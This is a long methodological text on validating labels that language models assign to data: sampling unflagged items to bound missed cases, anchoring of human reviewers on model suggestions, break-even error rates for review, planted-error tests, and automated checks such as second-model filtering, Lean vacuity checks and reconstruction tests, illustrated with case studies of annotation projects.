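A detector rejects most of a corpus without anyone reading those items. In the million-item corpus, 960,800 items are unflagged, and a project that reviews only the flagged items has no evidence of how many true cases the detector missed.

Suppose people read 1,000 unflagged items, chosen at random, and find no missed cases. This doesn't show that there are none. If a share r of the unflagged items were true cases, the chance of finding none in a sample of n would be (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level:

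highest plausible rate of misses ≈ 3 / n

With n at 1,000, the rate could be as high as 0.3%. Applied to 960,800 items, this allows about 2,900 missed cases. If reviewers have confirmed the 9,500 true cases among the flags, then:

lowest plausible recall = 9,500 / (9,500 + 2,900) = 77%

The detector's real recall is 95%, with 500 misses. A sample of 1,000 has about a 59% chance of containing none of those misses, and that result would show only that recall is above about 77%.

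Reading more items improves the recall estimate only slowly. Finding no missed cases in about 2,700 items would put recall above 90%. But if the corpus contains 500 missed cases, a sample of that size has about a 76% chance of including at least one, and each one found raises the plausible total.

If the detector gives scores, reviewers will find more misses by reading the rejected items just below the threshold. This is a good way to recover lost cases, but it does little to reduce uncertainty about the other rejected items. If half of a 1,000-item check goes to the 20,000 highest-scoring rejected items, only 500 checks are left for the other 940,800. Even if reviewers found no misses in those 500, there could still be more than 5,600 among the 940,800.

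The same reasoning applies to an annotator model that answers "none of these". If reviewers read only the posts that the model labelled as threats, they can remove false positives from that category but will never add the threats that the model missed.

### What do reviewers decide?

Reviewers should decide whether an item is a case before they choose its category. If the form lists only categories, reviewers cannot reject a false positive and can only move it from one wrong category to another. The second prompt in the "consider" study had the same flaw. The form needs one option to reject the item and another to mark that the text is not enough to decide.

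Reviewers need to read the source text, because a model's summary or explanation may leave out whatever contradicts its label. A message that the model summarised as "customer wants refund" might actually be a question about how refunds work.

Whether reviewers should see the model's label depends on the purpose of the review. Correcting the model's labels is faster than labelling from nothing. To measure the model's accuracy, however, reviewers should label without seeing its answers, which can influence them. If two or more people label the same items separately, their disagreements will also show which items or definitions are unclear.

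### A corpus of car advertisements

*Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) followed most of these steps and counted what happened at each. Its corpus, a joint project of Manchester Metropolitan University and the car sales website Autotrader UK, records which features British car advertisements mention, such as heated seats or cruise control. Because features differ between vehicles, each advertisement came with the catalogue for that exact car, which had about 150 entries on average and served as the codebook for that advertisement.

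| Step | Done by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mark mentions of features and suggest catalogue entries | Gemini models | A draft for each advertisement |
| Correct the marked mentions | More than 40 students | 1,538 advertisements |
| Choose the matching catalogue entries | Students | 5,440 mentions in 473 advertisements, of which 430 advertisements were kept |
| Compare a newer model with people | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1,301 mentions, kappa 0.68 |
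| Screen the annotators | The researchers | 2 of 44 removed, 30 records replaced |
| Match the mentions that people had not reached | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9,627 mentions |
| Drop entries outside the list offered | A program | 3 entries dropped |

2024-era versions of Gemini produced the first draft. They marked each phrase that seemed to name a feature and sorted the catalogue into groups of related entries, from which a program drew up shortlists. A program checked every answer. A stronger model fixed answers with broken formatting, but redid those with invented content from the original advertisement to avoid basing a correction on a hallucination.

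On average, the groups left out 40% of a catalogue's features and contained invented entries equal to 7% of the catalogue's size. A program put the missing features into the groups they most resembled. Without this repair, reviewers choosing from a shortlist might never have seen the right answer.

The students, most of them taking master's degrees in science and engineering, then checked the model's detection of features. They compared every marked phrase with the vehicle's specification, added features the model had missed and split phrases that combined two features. At least three people worked on each of 514 advertisements, and their agreement on the marked phrases, measured by F1, was 84.7%.

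About a week later, the annotators began assigning categories. For each confirmed mention, they chose from about 16 catalogue entries and could select none, one or several. Before each stage, they had a briefing and a practice round that the group discussed. They could also search the web and discuss difficult cases as they worked. This probably improved the labels, but agreement between annotators is weaker evidence because they did not always decide alone.

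The researchers dropped advertisements in which too many mentions had no match, leaving 430. Of the 5,364 mentions in these, 53 (1.0%) never received a decision about their category. The corpus records the features in those mentions as absent, so some of its "not mentioned" labels result from unfinished review.

### Testing the model and the annotators against each other

Annotators had marked far more mentions than they had time to match to the catalogue. Before giving the rest to Gemini 3.6 Flash, Ventirozos and colleagues had it redo 1,301 of the annotators' matching decisions using the same shortlists. The model agreed with the annotators slightly more (kappa 0.68) than they agreed with each other (0.64). The annotators' figure is based on only the 108 mentions that at least two of them had matched, while the model's is based on all 1,301, so the researchers conclude only that the model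 is about as reliable as one more annotator.

They had also developed the model's prompt on those 1,301 mentions, so its agreement on new ones is probably a little lower. Agreement also differed greatly between easy and hard items, which the averages don't show. The model's selection exactly matched the person's 74% of the time when the person had chosen one catalogue entry, but only 14% of the time when the person had chosen four or more. A project with limited time could let the model handle the single matches and send the others to people.

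The researchers then used the model to look for careless annotators. The model redid all 5,440 decisions, and the researchers compared each of the 44 annotators with it and, where possible, with other people. They had registered a rule in advance to remove anyone who did badly on both comparisons, but it removed nobody, partly because few mentions had more than one human label.

The researchers removed two annotators anyway, because their agreement with the model was very low (kappa 0.03 and 0.23). One of the two "annotators" was a pilot session. The researchers read every affected record and confirmed that the annotators had misunderstood the task. For example, the word "Alarm" was matched with a power socket and a leather steering wheel. The removals look justified, but the researchers departed from their own rule after seeing the results, and they filled the 30 gaps with the model's labels.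 Asking another person to label those 30 mentions would have kept model labels out of the human-labelled part of the corpus. The researchers did exclude the affected advertisements from a later test that was meant to use only human labels.

Gemini then matched the remaining 9,627 mentions. A program checked these and the 1,301 from the comparison, and dropped the three out-of-list entries.

To look for wrong entries on the list, the researchers had two other models examine 1,445 of the new matches. Both rejected the same 17, or 1.2%, including one that had matched "Speed Limiter" with cruise control. This check could not find missing matches, which were probably the larger problem. On the 1,301 mentions, 79% of Gemini's matches agreed with the human ones, but Gemini found only 63% of the matches that people made. Some of the human matches were wrong, so the real shortfall is smaller. Checking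 only the matches a model proposes does not catch the ones it missed, and reviewing only flags has the same limitation.

### A check that came six months late

People checked the labels for Brasil Participativo, a Brazilian government website where citizens propose policies, only after the project had relied on them. Ferreira and Rocha (2025) report in *From Pre-labeling to Production* that the website's developers lacked experts to label the proposals. In April 2025, they used Gemma 3, a model small enough to run on their own computer, to sort 10,186 records into 36 categories in about 95 minutes. They then used the labels as their reference for about six months while building other classifiers.

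In October, three experts labelled 200 of the proposals separately, without automated tools and without seeing the model's labels. At least two of them agreed on 159 proposals. The model's label matched the majority label for 80 of these, or 50.3% (kappa 0.48).

The experts left the other 41 items unsettled. Depending on how those were decided, the model would have been right on between 80 (40%) and 121 (61%) of the 200 items. Even the higher figure is poor for labels that had served as the standard of correctness. A classifier that copied them perfectly would have learned many mistakes and still received a perfect score on tests based on the same labels.

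Ferreira and Rocha report an overall kappa of 0.65 for agreement among their three experts, but the figures for pairs of experts are 0.81, 0.34 and 0.32. An overall figure is normally close to the average of the pairs, which is 0.49, so the overall and pairwise figures may have been calculated on different items. The pairwise figures also show that one expert labelled very differently from the other two. The majority label was therefore often just the view of the two who agreed, and a discussion might have shown whether the third had misread the categories or noticed something the others had missed.

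The sample of 200 showed that the labels were unreliable, but with 36 categories it averaged fewer than six items per category, too few to show which categories to repair first. Labelling the sample in April would have revealed the problem before anyone trained a classifier on the data.

### Checking every item

Full review is realistic when a dataset is small. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers about how researchers test language technology. They read and summarised each paper, then used the summaries to develop a codebook of 22 concerns, such as errors in reference labels or misuse of statistical tests. They also assigned each paper to a broad area, which limited the concerns a model could choose.

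Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 labelled all the papers independently and gave 217 of them exactly the same set of concerns (kappa 0.84). A third model, GPT-6 Astra, examined the other 40 papers alongside both sets of labels and could choose either set or write a new one.

The researchers then checked all 257 papers, including the 217 on which the models had agreed. They compared every label with the paper's text and the codebook's definition, and rejected labels for concerns the paper only mentioned in passing. They also looked for concerns the models had missed. Checking only the 40 disputed papers would have saved most of this work, but any mistake that both models made would have stayed in the results.

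Their account of the method doesn't give the number of labels they changed, which would have shown how often two agreeing models were both wrong on this task. If they had changed only two or three of the 217 matching sets, a random sample might have been enough next time, but 40 changed sets would clearly have justified full review.

### Settling disagreements and changing the rules

Reviewers can disagree because one of them made a mistake or because the codebook does not cover the item. Discussion resolves a mistake, but a gap in the codebook will cause the same disagreement again until someone writes a rule. Malyi and colleagues report that when two expert organisations labelled the same wind-turbine data in an earlier comparison, the resulting failure rates differed by more than 300% for some turbine parts. Differences that large are more likely to come from different rules than from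 occasional mistakes.

The two reviewers of FOLIO and MALLS each checked half of the items and then went over the other's half. On 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items, they disagreed about whether the formula was correct, and they discussed each case until they agreed. They also found that 17.8% of the sentences in FOLIO and 51% in MALLS had more than one defensible meaning. For example, "either monkeys or birds" may or may not allow an animal to be both. The reviewers adopted one reading for each common type of ambiguity and marked the ambiguous items so that anyone who prefers another reading can find them.

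New rules also need testing. Ventirozos and colleagues first told the model to match only clear cases, and it missed many entries. When they told it to choose every plausible entry, the word "alloys" matched 23 kinds of alloy wheel. The final instructions let a vague word match only equipment listed in the car's specification. Compared with the first instructions, these raised the share of people's matches that the model also found from 57% to 63%, but lowered the share of the model's matches that agreed with people's from 84% to 79%.

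When a rule changes, the direction of the change determines which earlier items people have to relabel. If a project narrows its definition of a complaint, reviewers only need to check the emails already labelled as complaints, since some no longer qualify. If it broadens the definition, the new complaints are among the emails that were not labelled as complaints. This group is usually much larger, so the project may need to run the model on it again and draw a new sample.

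The corrected dataset should keep the original label beside the new one. The released version of FOLIO and MALLS gives the old and new formulas, whether the old one was wrong, and a short reason for each correction. Readers can then undo corrections they disagree with, and researchers can count each kind of error in the original labels. Dhar and colleagues also recorded their corrections and reasons.

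Each record should identify the version of the source data as well as the versions of the model and the codebook. The Brazilian team received its data as files without version numbers, and Ferreira and Rocha found that some earlier results could not be reproduced exactly once the files had changed. Recording whether each item was selected for review at random or through a targeted queue is just as important, because any later statistical correction depends on it.

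## Do human reviewers catch the model's errors?

Reviewers who read every flag in the million-item corpus will remove only the false positives they recognise. If they recognised 60% of the false positives and wrongly rejected 2% of the true cases, precision would rise only from 24% to 44%. The benefit of review therefore depends on how well people spot a wrong label after a model has suggested it.

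### When there is no clear right answer

People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Automation bias can add to this effect when the answer comes from a machine. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects labels. They mainly used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, with a codebook of 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five crowdworkers read each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

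One group worked unaided. The others saw GPT-4's labels as a list of suggested tags, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form. Across this experiment and further runs using Llama 3.1 and conversations from Boston, 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations.

The suggestions saved no time. Unaided workers took 54 seconds per quote and the groups with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79, though part of the difference came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions felt more confident, but they failed simple checks of their understanding about as often as the others. Their labels moved a long way towards the model's:

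| Workers who had to choose a label | Overlap with GPT-4, unaided | Overlap with GPT-4, suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Unaided workers found four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's list found 19, a gap large enough to change a finding. Telling people that the tags came from AI had little effect.

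Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same GPT-4 labels against both sets of human labels. The average F1 was 0.47 against the labels people made unaided and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. For "Health Education & Support", F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

This is circular, because the model helped to write the answers used to mark it. Suppose a model agrees with unaided people on a share a of the items, and people who see its suggestion switch to it in a share s of the cases where they would have disagreed:

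measured agreement = a + s(1 − a)

The overestimate is largest for weak models. If s is 50%, a model with 60% real agreement appears to have 80%, and one with 20% appears to have 60%.

Some of the workers' changes may have been improvements, since GPT-4's output could have included themes they had overlooked. Without expert labels for the same quotes, we can't tell which changes were improvements and which were deference to the model. The score would have risen in either case, so the rise is not evidence that the model was right.

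These were subjective tasks, the workers were not specialists, and both models are now old. People also edit suggestions heavily in some settings. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), a study of detailed linguistic annotation, people built 17.5% of the final annotations from scratch and improved another 65%, and the suggestions saved them little time.

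### When the answer can be looked up

Beck, Eckman and colleagues chose a task with objective answers for *Bias in the Loop* (2025). They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for one year and one type of emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, and participants had to judge whether it was correct. Experts had already established the right values. The researchers had written the "AI" answers themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on the same material.

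The experiment randomly varied three conditions. Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could win a bonus for being in the most accurate tenth. The scores covered the other seven tables, four with wrong figures and three with correct ones. Participants judged about two-thirds of these correctly, compared with the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every figure.

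Reviewers caught some kinds of mistake more often than others. They caught 82% of figures with a misspelling, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or type of emissions. They caught only 31% of figures that broke a rule for valid values, although the rules were on every screen. In one table the figure was correct, but reviewers had to know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to recognise this, and only 21% accepted it.

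An unsupported label is closer to the rule-breaking figures than to a misspelling, because reviewers can't find it by matching two numbers.

The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, which 1,230 of the participants had reported in a survey a week earlier. People sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they rejected more correct figures. People who spent longer on the task, and those aged 35 or over, also missed fewer errors. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions had a clear effect.

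Requiring reviewers to type in the correct value for each figure they rejected made them reject fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures but changed fewer correct ones to wrong ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people check and correct the figures, so that checkers can't save themselves work by accepting a wrong one.

Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment does not show whether people would have done better without them. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, far more than in most datasets, and reviewers who rarely see errors may look less carefully.

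Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, did include an unaided group. They had 450 people report illegal posts and choose the provision of German criminal law that each post broke. Of the two groups that had help, one saw a single suggested provision with a reason, and the other saw arguments for and against several. Each person in these two groups got correct assistance on one illegal post and faulty assistance on another.

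When the AI's assistance was faulty, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often than those who saw a single suggestion. Their wrong choices were also legally closer to the right one, especially when the AI had proposed a similar provision or one that was too broad. The single suggestion sped up decisions when it was correct, but it did not improve the reasons people wrote in their reports and could make them worse than the unaided group's.

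People reviewing a model's work can also produce more accurate data than people working without one. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two ways of collecting 9,341 facts from 63 studies for medical reviews. In one, versions of Claude extracted the facts and a person verified them. In the other, people did everything. The method using Claude was 91.0% accurate, compared with 89.0% for the human-only method, and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Missing facts were the most common error in both. The results show that deference to a model need not make the final data worse when the model is good and each fact can be checked in the source. However, because the figures compare complete procedures, they do not show how many of Claude's errors the reviewers caught.

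### When review makes the labels worse

Reviewers also change some right labels to wrong ones. If e is the error rate before review, c the share of wrong labels that reviewers correct and o the share of right labels that they overturn, then:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

The first part is the errors they miss and the second is the errors they add. With c at 60% and o at 2%, 10,000 labels would change as follows:

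| Error rate before | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels spoiled | Errors left | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 of 1,000 | 180 of 9,000 | 580 | 5.8% |
| 5% | 300 of 500 | 190 of 9,500 | 390 | 3.9% |
| 2% | 120 of 200 | 196 of 9,800 | 276 | 2.8% |

In the last row, the reviewers leave the dataset worse than they found it. Review helps only when it corrects more labels than it spoils, so e × c has to be greater than (1 − e) × o. Rearranged, this gives the break-even point:

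e > o / (c + o) = 0.02 / 0.62 = 3.2%

Repeating the same review would lower a 10% error rate to 5.8%, then 4.2%, then 3.6%, but never below 3.2%. In practice the rate would probably settle higher, because the errors that survive the first round are harder to see.

The break-even point depends heavily on how often reviewers overturn correct labels. It falls to 1.6% if they overturn 1% of them and rises to 7.7% if they overturn 5%. It also rises if reviewers replace some wrong labels with other wrong labels. If only 80% of their replacements are correct, c is effectively 48% and the break-even point is 4%.

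Real reviewers can do much worse than in this example. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, first alone and then with a model's scores in view. The researchers had replaced some of these scores with wrong ones, at least two points off on a five-point scale. The raters disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the correct scores. If every disagreement had led to a change, review would have helped only if more than 18.5% of the model's scores were wrong.

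These rates affect which labels are worth reviewing. In the earlier example of 1,000 labels, a queue of 200 low-confidence labels contained 60 errors and the other 800 contained 40. Reviewers with these rates would reduce the errors in the queue to about 48, but if they also reviewed the other 800 labels, they would increase the errors there to about 98.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which a full check of a financial summary takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 27 / 600, or 4.5%. This assumes the check always finds the error. If it has a 60% chance of finding it, the threshold rises to 7.5%.

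### Hiding the suggestion

The surest way to prevent anchoring is to have people choose a label before they see the model's. The main annotators for *WhoSaidIt* labelled this way, and a senior expert later examined selected cases where the model disagreed with them. The auditor of *MIRROR* worked from a file without the automated scores.

Hiding the model's suggestions from reviewers loses whatever time the suggestions would have saved. The workers in Schroeder and colleagues' study would have lost no time, while the reviewers in Gartlehner and colleagues' study might have lost 41 minutes per study reviewed. Hiding the suggestions only in the random sample used to measure accuracy reduces the time lost.

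Making a first judgement also makes people less likely to change their minds when they should. Dong and colleagues' raters gave their own ratings before they saw the model's scores. When the model's score was a planted error, they revised only 21% of their ratings, and only 17% of those revisions moved towards the false score. When the model's score was correct, they revised 17% of their ratings. Their average error on items whose scores had not been altered still fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but some of that gain could be practice, because the study had no comparison group that rated twice without seeing the model's scores.

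Some projects show reviewers the model's output but try to weaken its influence. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) has reviewers pick a label from the full list rather than click "approve" or "reject". *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) shows them two conflicting outputs, so they have no single suggestion to accept. When Dunivin and colleagues audited flagged emails, the reviewer read the model's reasoning but could use it only to find the relevant lines. The reviewer had to judge validity from the email and the definition. Dunivin and colleagues acknowledge that the model's framing may still have influenced the reviewer.

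In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues redesigned the screen people use to check AI agents' work so that it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the new screen, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The break-even formula requires c and o, and reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to either. A project can estimate both directly by mixing items with known labels into the review queue, some with a wrong suggestion and some with a right one. The estimate of c is the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers correct, and the estimate of o is the share of right suggestions that they overturn.

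Scientific journal editors have run similar tests on peer reviewers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and that training the reviewers helped little.

Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble the model's real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of the misspelled figures but only 31% of the rule-breaking ones, so a test made only of misspelled figures would have overstated how well they caught rule-breaking ones. The planted errors also need to be similar in size to the real ones, because Dong and colleagues' raters caught 29% of the scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Wrong labels that people found in an earlier audit make more realistic tests than invented ones.

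Some planted errors also turn out to be defensible. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores and had to discard eight of them, because the experts did not clearly agree or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video.

The main drawback is that reviewers spend time on items whose answers the project already knows. The project also has to remove the planted labels before releasing the data. With 100 planted errors, an observed catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Measuring the overturn rate takes more items because the rate is so small. If reviewers overturn 2% of 500 correct labels, the margin is about 1.2 points, so the break-even point could be from about 1.3% to 5%.

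### Evidence for each decision

*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) recommends that people mark the words that justify each label. Its annotators had labelled whole sentences, and the researchers struggled to evaluate the labels because they couldn't tell which expression each person had reacted to. Marking the words lets a second reader check a label quickly. It also makes an unsupported label harder to approve, because the reviewer can't find words that justify it.

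Having to mark a passage also takes effort, which affects what people decide. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises experiments in which people relied less on wrong AI output when checking took less work or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. If reviewers have to mark a passage only when they reject a label, they will probably reject fewer, as Beck and colleagues' participants did when rejection meant more typing. Requiring a passage when they accept a label as well removes that incentive. The model can propose a passage to save time, but the reviewer may then see only the lines that favour its label.

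### Two reviewers, and a record for each

A second reviewer can help or harm, depending on the rule for combining the two verdicts. The table is based on the assumption that each reviewer independently catches 60% of wrong labels and overturns 2% of correct ones.

| Rule | Wrong labels caught | Right labels overturned | A 10% error rate becomes | A 2% error rate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 2% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
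| Either of two can overturn a label | 84% | 4% | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| Both must reject it | 36% | 0.04% | 6.4% | 1.3% |

When the labels are already good, requiring both reviewers to reject a label before it is overturned makes review useful rather than harmful. Letting either reviewer overturn a label removes more errors when the labels are poor. Adjudicating the labels on which the reviewers disagree can combine some of both advantages, but takes even more time.

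Two reviewers are rarely fully independent. If both see the same wrong suggestion, they may both accept it, and if both misread a rule in the same way, they will make the same mistake. Their agreement can then be mistaken for evidence that the label is correct. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, after workers had seen GPT-4's suggestions, the labels that all five chose overlapped with GPT-4's far more often. This would also have raised any measure of agreement among the workers.

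Averages also hide differences between reviewers. A reviewer who accepts every label catches no errors but never overturns a correct label, while a suspicious one may find most errors and also reject many correct labels. Planted items can reveal these differences if each reviewer sees enough of them. The project can then retrain people, or give the suspicious reviewer the queue with the most errors. Recruiting AI sceptics for a dataset with very few errors would be a mistake, since their extra rejections could do more harm than good.

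### When people really disagree

All these rates are calculated as if each item had one right label. Nakamura and colleagues found that pairs of experts agreed on 93% of texts in general comparisons but on only 60% of texts where language models strongly disagreed with one another. Some of that disagreement will be error, since people make more mistakes on hard texts. But training does not always remove disagreement. The three people in Liu and colleagues' study still disagreed often after three rounds of practice and discussion, as did the students who matched car features.

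Sometimes the text supports two readings. In *WhoSaidIt*, a remark about driving may suggest an adult speaker in some countries, but in others teenagers may drive too. The revised "male" and "female" labels closely matched the originals in Japanese and Italian (kappa above 0.9) but hardly matched them in English and Chinese (below 0.1), because annotators had inferred gender in different ways.

To tell a mistake from a real disagreement, the project can ask each reviewer which passage and rule they based the label on. If both reviewers followed the codebook and no new rule would settle the disagreement, the item is ambiguous. *WhoSaidIt* added rules for ambiguities that kept recurring. In the remaining doubtful cases, it kept the annotator's original label unless there was clear evidence against it, and stored one yes-or-no answer per item. This is practical for a company that needs a decision,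 but the final labels alone don't show which items were borderline.

A fuller record includes each person's label from before any discussion, the final decision with its reason, and a mark for items with more than one defensible label. The form has to allow for such items. Liu and colleagues, for example, let the expert who compared pairs of label sets answer "both adequate" or "neither adequate" instead of picking a winner.

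With separate labels, an analysis can also report how much its result depends on ambiguous items. Suppose 150 of 1,000 emails are clearly complaints, and another 100 are ambiguous, with three of five reviewers calling each one a complaint. A majority vote gives 25% complaints, while counting each ambiguous email as 0.6 of a complaint gives 21%. The full range is 15% to 25%, depending on how many of the ambiguous emails are counted. A project can also report a model's accuracy on the clear items alone, so that the model isn't marked wrong for choosing a reading that two of the five reviewers shared.

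## Can another model do the checking instead?

One person would need about 330 hours to read the 39,200 flagged items in the million-item corpus. A second language model could read them for about $40, at a tenth of a cent per item. Human reviewers miss many errors and overturn some correct labels, so a second model can replace them if it does the job at least as well.

### Filtering flags with a second model

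In a second pass, a model receives an item with the label the first model gave it and decides whether to keep the label. Suppose it removes 90% of the detector's 29,700 false flags and wrongly removes 5% of its 9,500 correct ones. That leaves 2,970 false flags and 9,025 correct ones, which raises precision from 24% to 75% and lowers recall from 95% to 90%. Human reviewers who recognised 60% of the false flags would have raised precision only to 44%.

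*AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature* (Macalaba and Solatorio, 2026) describes a World Bank system in which one model checks another's labels. A small model finds mentions of datasets in research papers, such as "Somalia Demographic and Health Survey". A larger language model then reads the passage, the list of mentions and a definition of a dataset, and marks each mention "keep" or "remove" with a reason. The larger model removes organisations, policy documents and economic models that the small model mistook for datasets. The remaining mentions become training data for the next version of the small model, and nobody has to review the decisions.

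The final model had a precision of 0.99 to 1.00 on three collections of documents, with recall between 0.81 and 0.93. The best version of the earlier system had a precision of 0.69. But the new system also has a different design, and Macalaba and Solatorio do not report its precision without the second pass, so the pass may account for much of the gain or very little. People also labelled part of the training data. The second model is told not to add mentions, so it can't recover any that the first one missed.

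A second pass can also miss many errors. After GPT-5 rechecked its own flags on research papers, about one in six were still false.

### Checks that a program can run

A program can check some labels without judgement, for instance by searching an item for a quotation. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) applies the same idea to mathematics, using language models to translate formulas from a reference work into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean guarantees that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that it matches the original. A mistranslated theorem is therefore similar to an unsupported label, because its form is valid but its content is wrong.

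Their method combines two checks by language models with two mechanical ones:

- **Direct comparison.** A model compares the Lean version with the original.
- **Back-translation.** One model translates the Lean version into English, and another compares the result with the original.
- **Numerical check.** A program picks values for the variables and calculates whether the formula holds.
- **Vacuity check.** A program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions probably contradict one another, since contradictory assumptions can prove anything.

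The table compares the combined method with using GPT-5.5 as the only judge. Statements count as correct or incorrect according to the labels in each dataset.

| Statements | Accepted statements that were incorrect, all checks | Same, GPT-5.5 alone | Correct statements flagged, all checks | Same, GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Graduate mathematics | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
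| Undergraduate mathematics | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

Part of the advantage comes from using more checks, since each one can only add flags. But the mechanical checks also found defects that every model judge missed. In one case, the book listed the zeros of a function in order of absolute value, while the Lean version ordered them by their real parts. The Lean proof established nothing because no list could satisfy all of its assumptions, and only the vacuity check caught this.

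In another case, the translation was faithful but the original statement was wrong. The original implied that a single constant C satisfies |z| ≤ C|z|² for every z between 0 and 1. Dividing by |z|² gives C ≥ 1/|z|, which no constant can satisfy for every such z because 1/|z| grows without limit as z approaches 0. The numerical check found the error, but all the model judges accepted the statement.

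Such cases also make the false-alarm figures too high. In the graduate dataset, the numerical check flagged 41 statements labelled correct, and experts found real defects in all 41. Across all the checks, they found 61 defects and 35 false alarms among the statements labelled correct. It took experts to establish this, and Mei and Douglas keep people at every stage of their own project. Each formula must pass the checks or go into a file explaining why it failed, and only a person can approve one that failed.

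The checks have gaps too. The numerical check can't handle many limits and infinite sums, and it can miss a formula that fails only at a few isolated points. Most labelling tasks also give a program much less to calculate.

### Rebuilding the text from its label

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, proposes a test for labels that depend on judgement. Under this test, a label is valid if a model can use it to write text that resembles the original.

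Suppose a model labels a passage from a bank's annual report as negative. The model then writes 100 new passages from the label "negative" and a rough description of the topic, style and length. A program turns all the passages into embeddings and calculates the original's average similarity to the new ones. It also compares the new passages with one another to find out how much similarity to expect. The label fails if the original is less similar to the new passages than 95% of them are to one another.

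The result counts only if the model passes two preliminary tests. It must label "negative" nearly all the passages it wrote to fit that label, and the passages it wrote for different labels must differ clearly. Without the second test, a model that wrote much the same text for every label would appear to confirm every label.

In Hansen's example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet labelled the bank's passage negative, and the label narrowly passed the test, with a similarity of 0.623 against a threshold of 0.620. The model also wrongly labelled the passage as discussing investments, and that label failed, with a similarity of 0.55 against a threshold of 0.59. On a five-point scale, the test could not assess the label "mostly negative" for two passages, because the model gave that label to only 5% to 7% of the texts it had written to be mostly negative.

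Hansen then compared the method with human labels on two samples of 100 sentences from financial news. Where the human labellers had all agreed, the test accepted 82% of the model's labels, and 92% matched the human ones. Where people had often disagreed, the test accepted 68%, and 65% matched. Some accepted labels contradicted the human ones. People had labelled these sentences neutral, but some described events that could affect a company's share price, so the model may have been right.

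Another explanation is that the test favours the model's own interpretation, because the same model labels the text and writes the new passages. Hansen acknowledges that if a model swapped "positive" and "negative" in both steps, the errors would cancel out and the labels would pass, but considers this highly unlikely. It seems more likely that a model would misread a definition the same way in both steps. Suppose a codebook reserves "complaint" for customers who want something put right, but the model applies it to any mention of a problem. When asked to write complaints, it will write messages that mention problems, and these will resemble the wrongly labelled originals. The test measures how consistently a model uses a label, so labels can pass even when they don't match the codebook's definitions.

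The test also rejected some sensible labels. It can't be used for content that a model refuses to write, such as hate speech, even if the model recognises that content well.

### When may a model stand in for a person?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with people directly. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and counts the items on which the model agrees with the remaining people at least as well as the left-out person does. It then makes the same count for the left-out person. Ties count for both, and the model wins against that person if:

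model's share > person's share − ε

The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the model's labels. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs most. The model wins against a person if it meets the condition by more than chance would explain, and it passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose that on 100 emails, the model does at least as well as one annotator on 82, and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 85. The model is three points behind. With an allowance of 0.2 it is clearly ahead, but with 0.1 its lead could be due to chance. A model that passes is therefore good enough considering its cost, but may still be slightly worse than a person.

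Six models from the GPT-4o generation were tested on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied within datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape.

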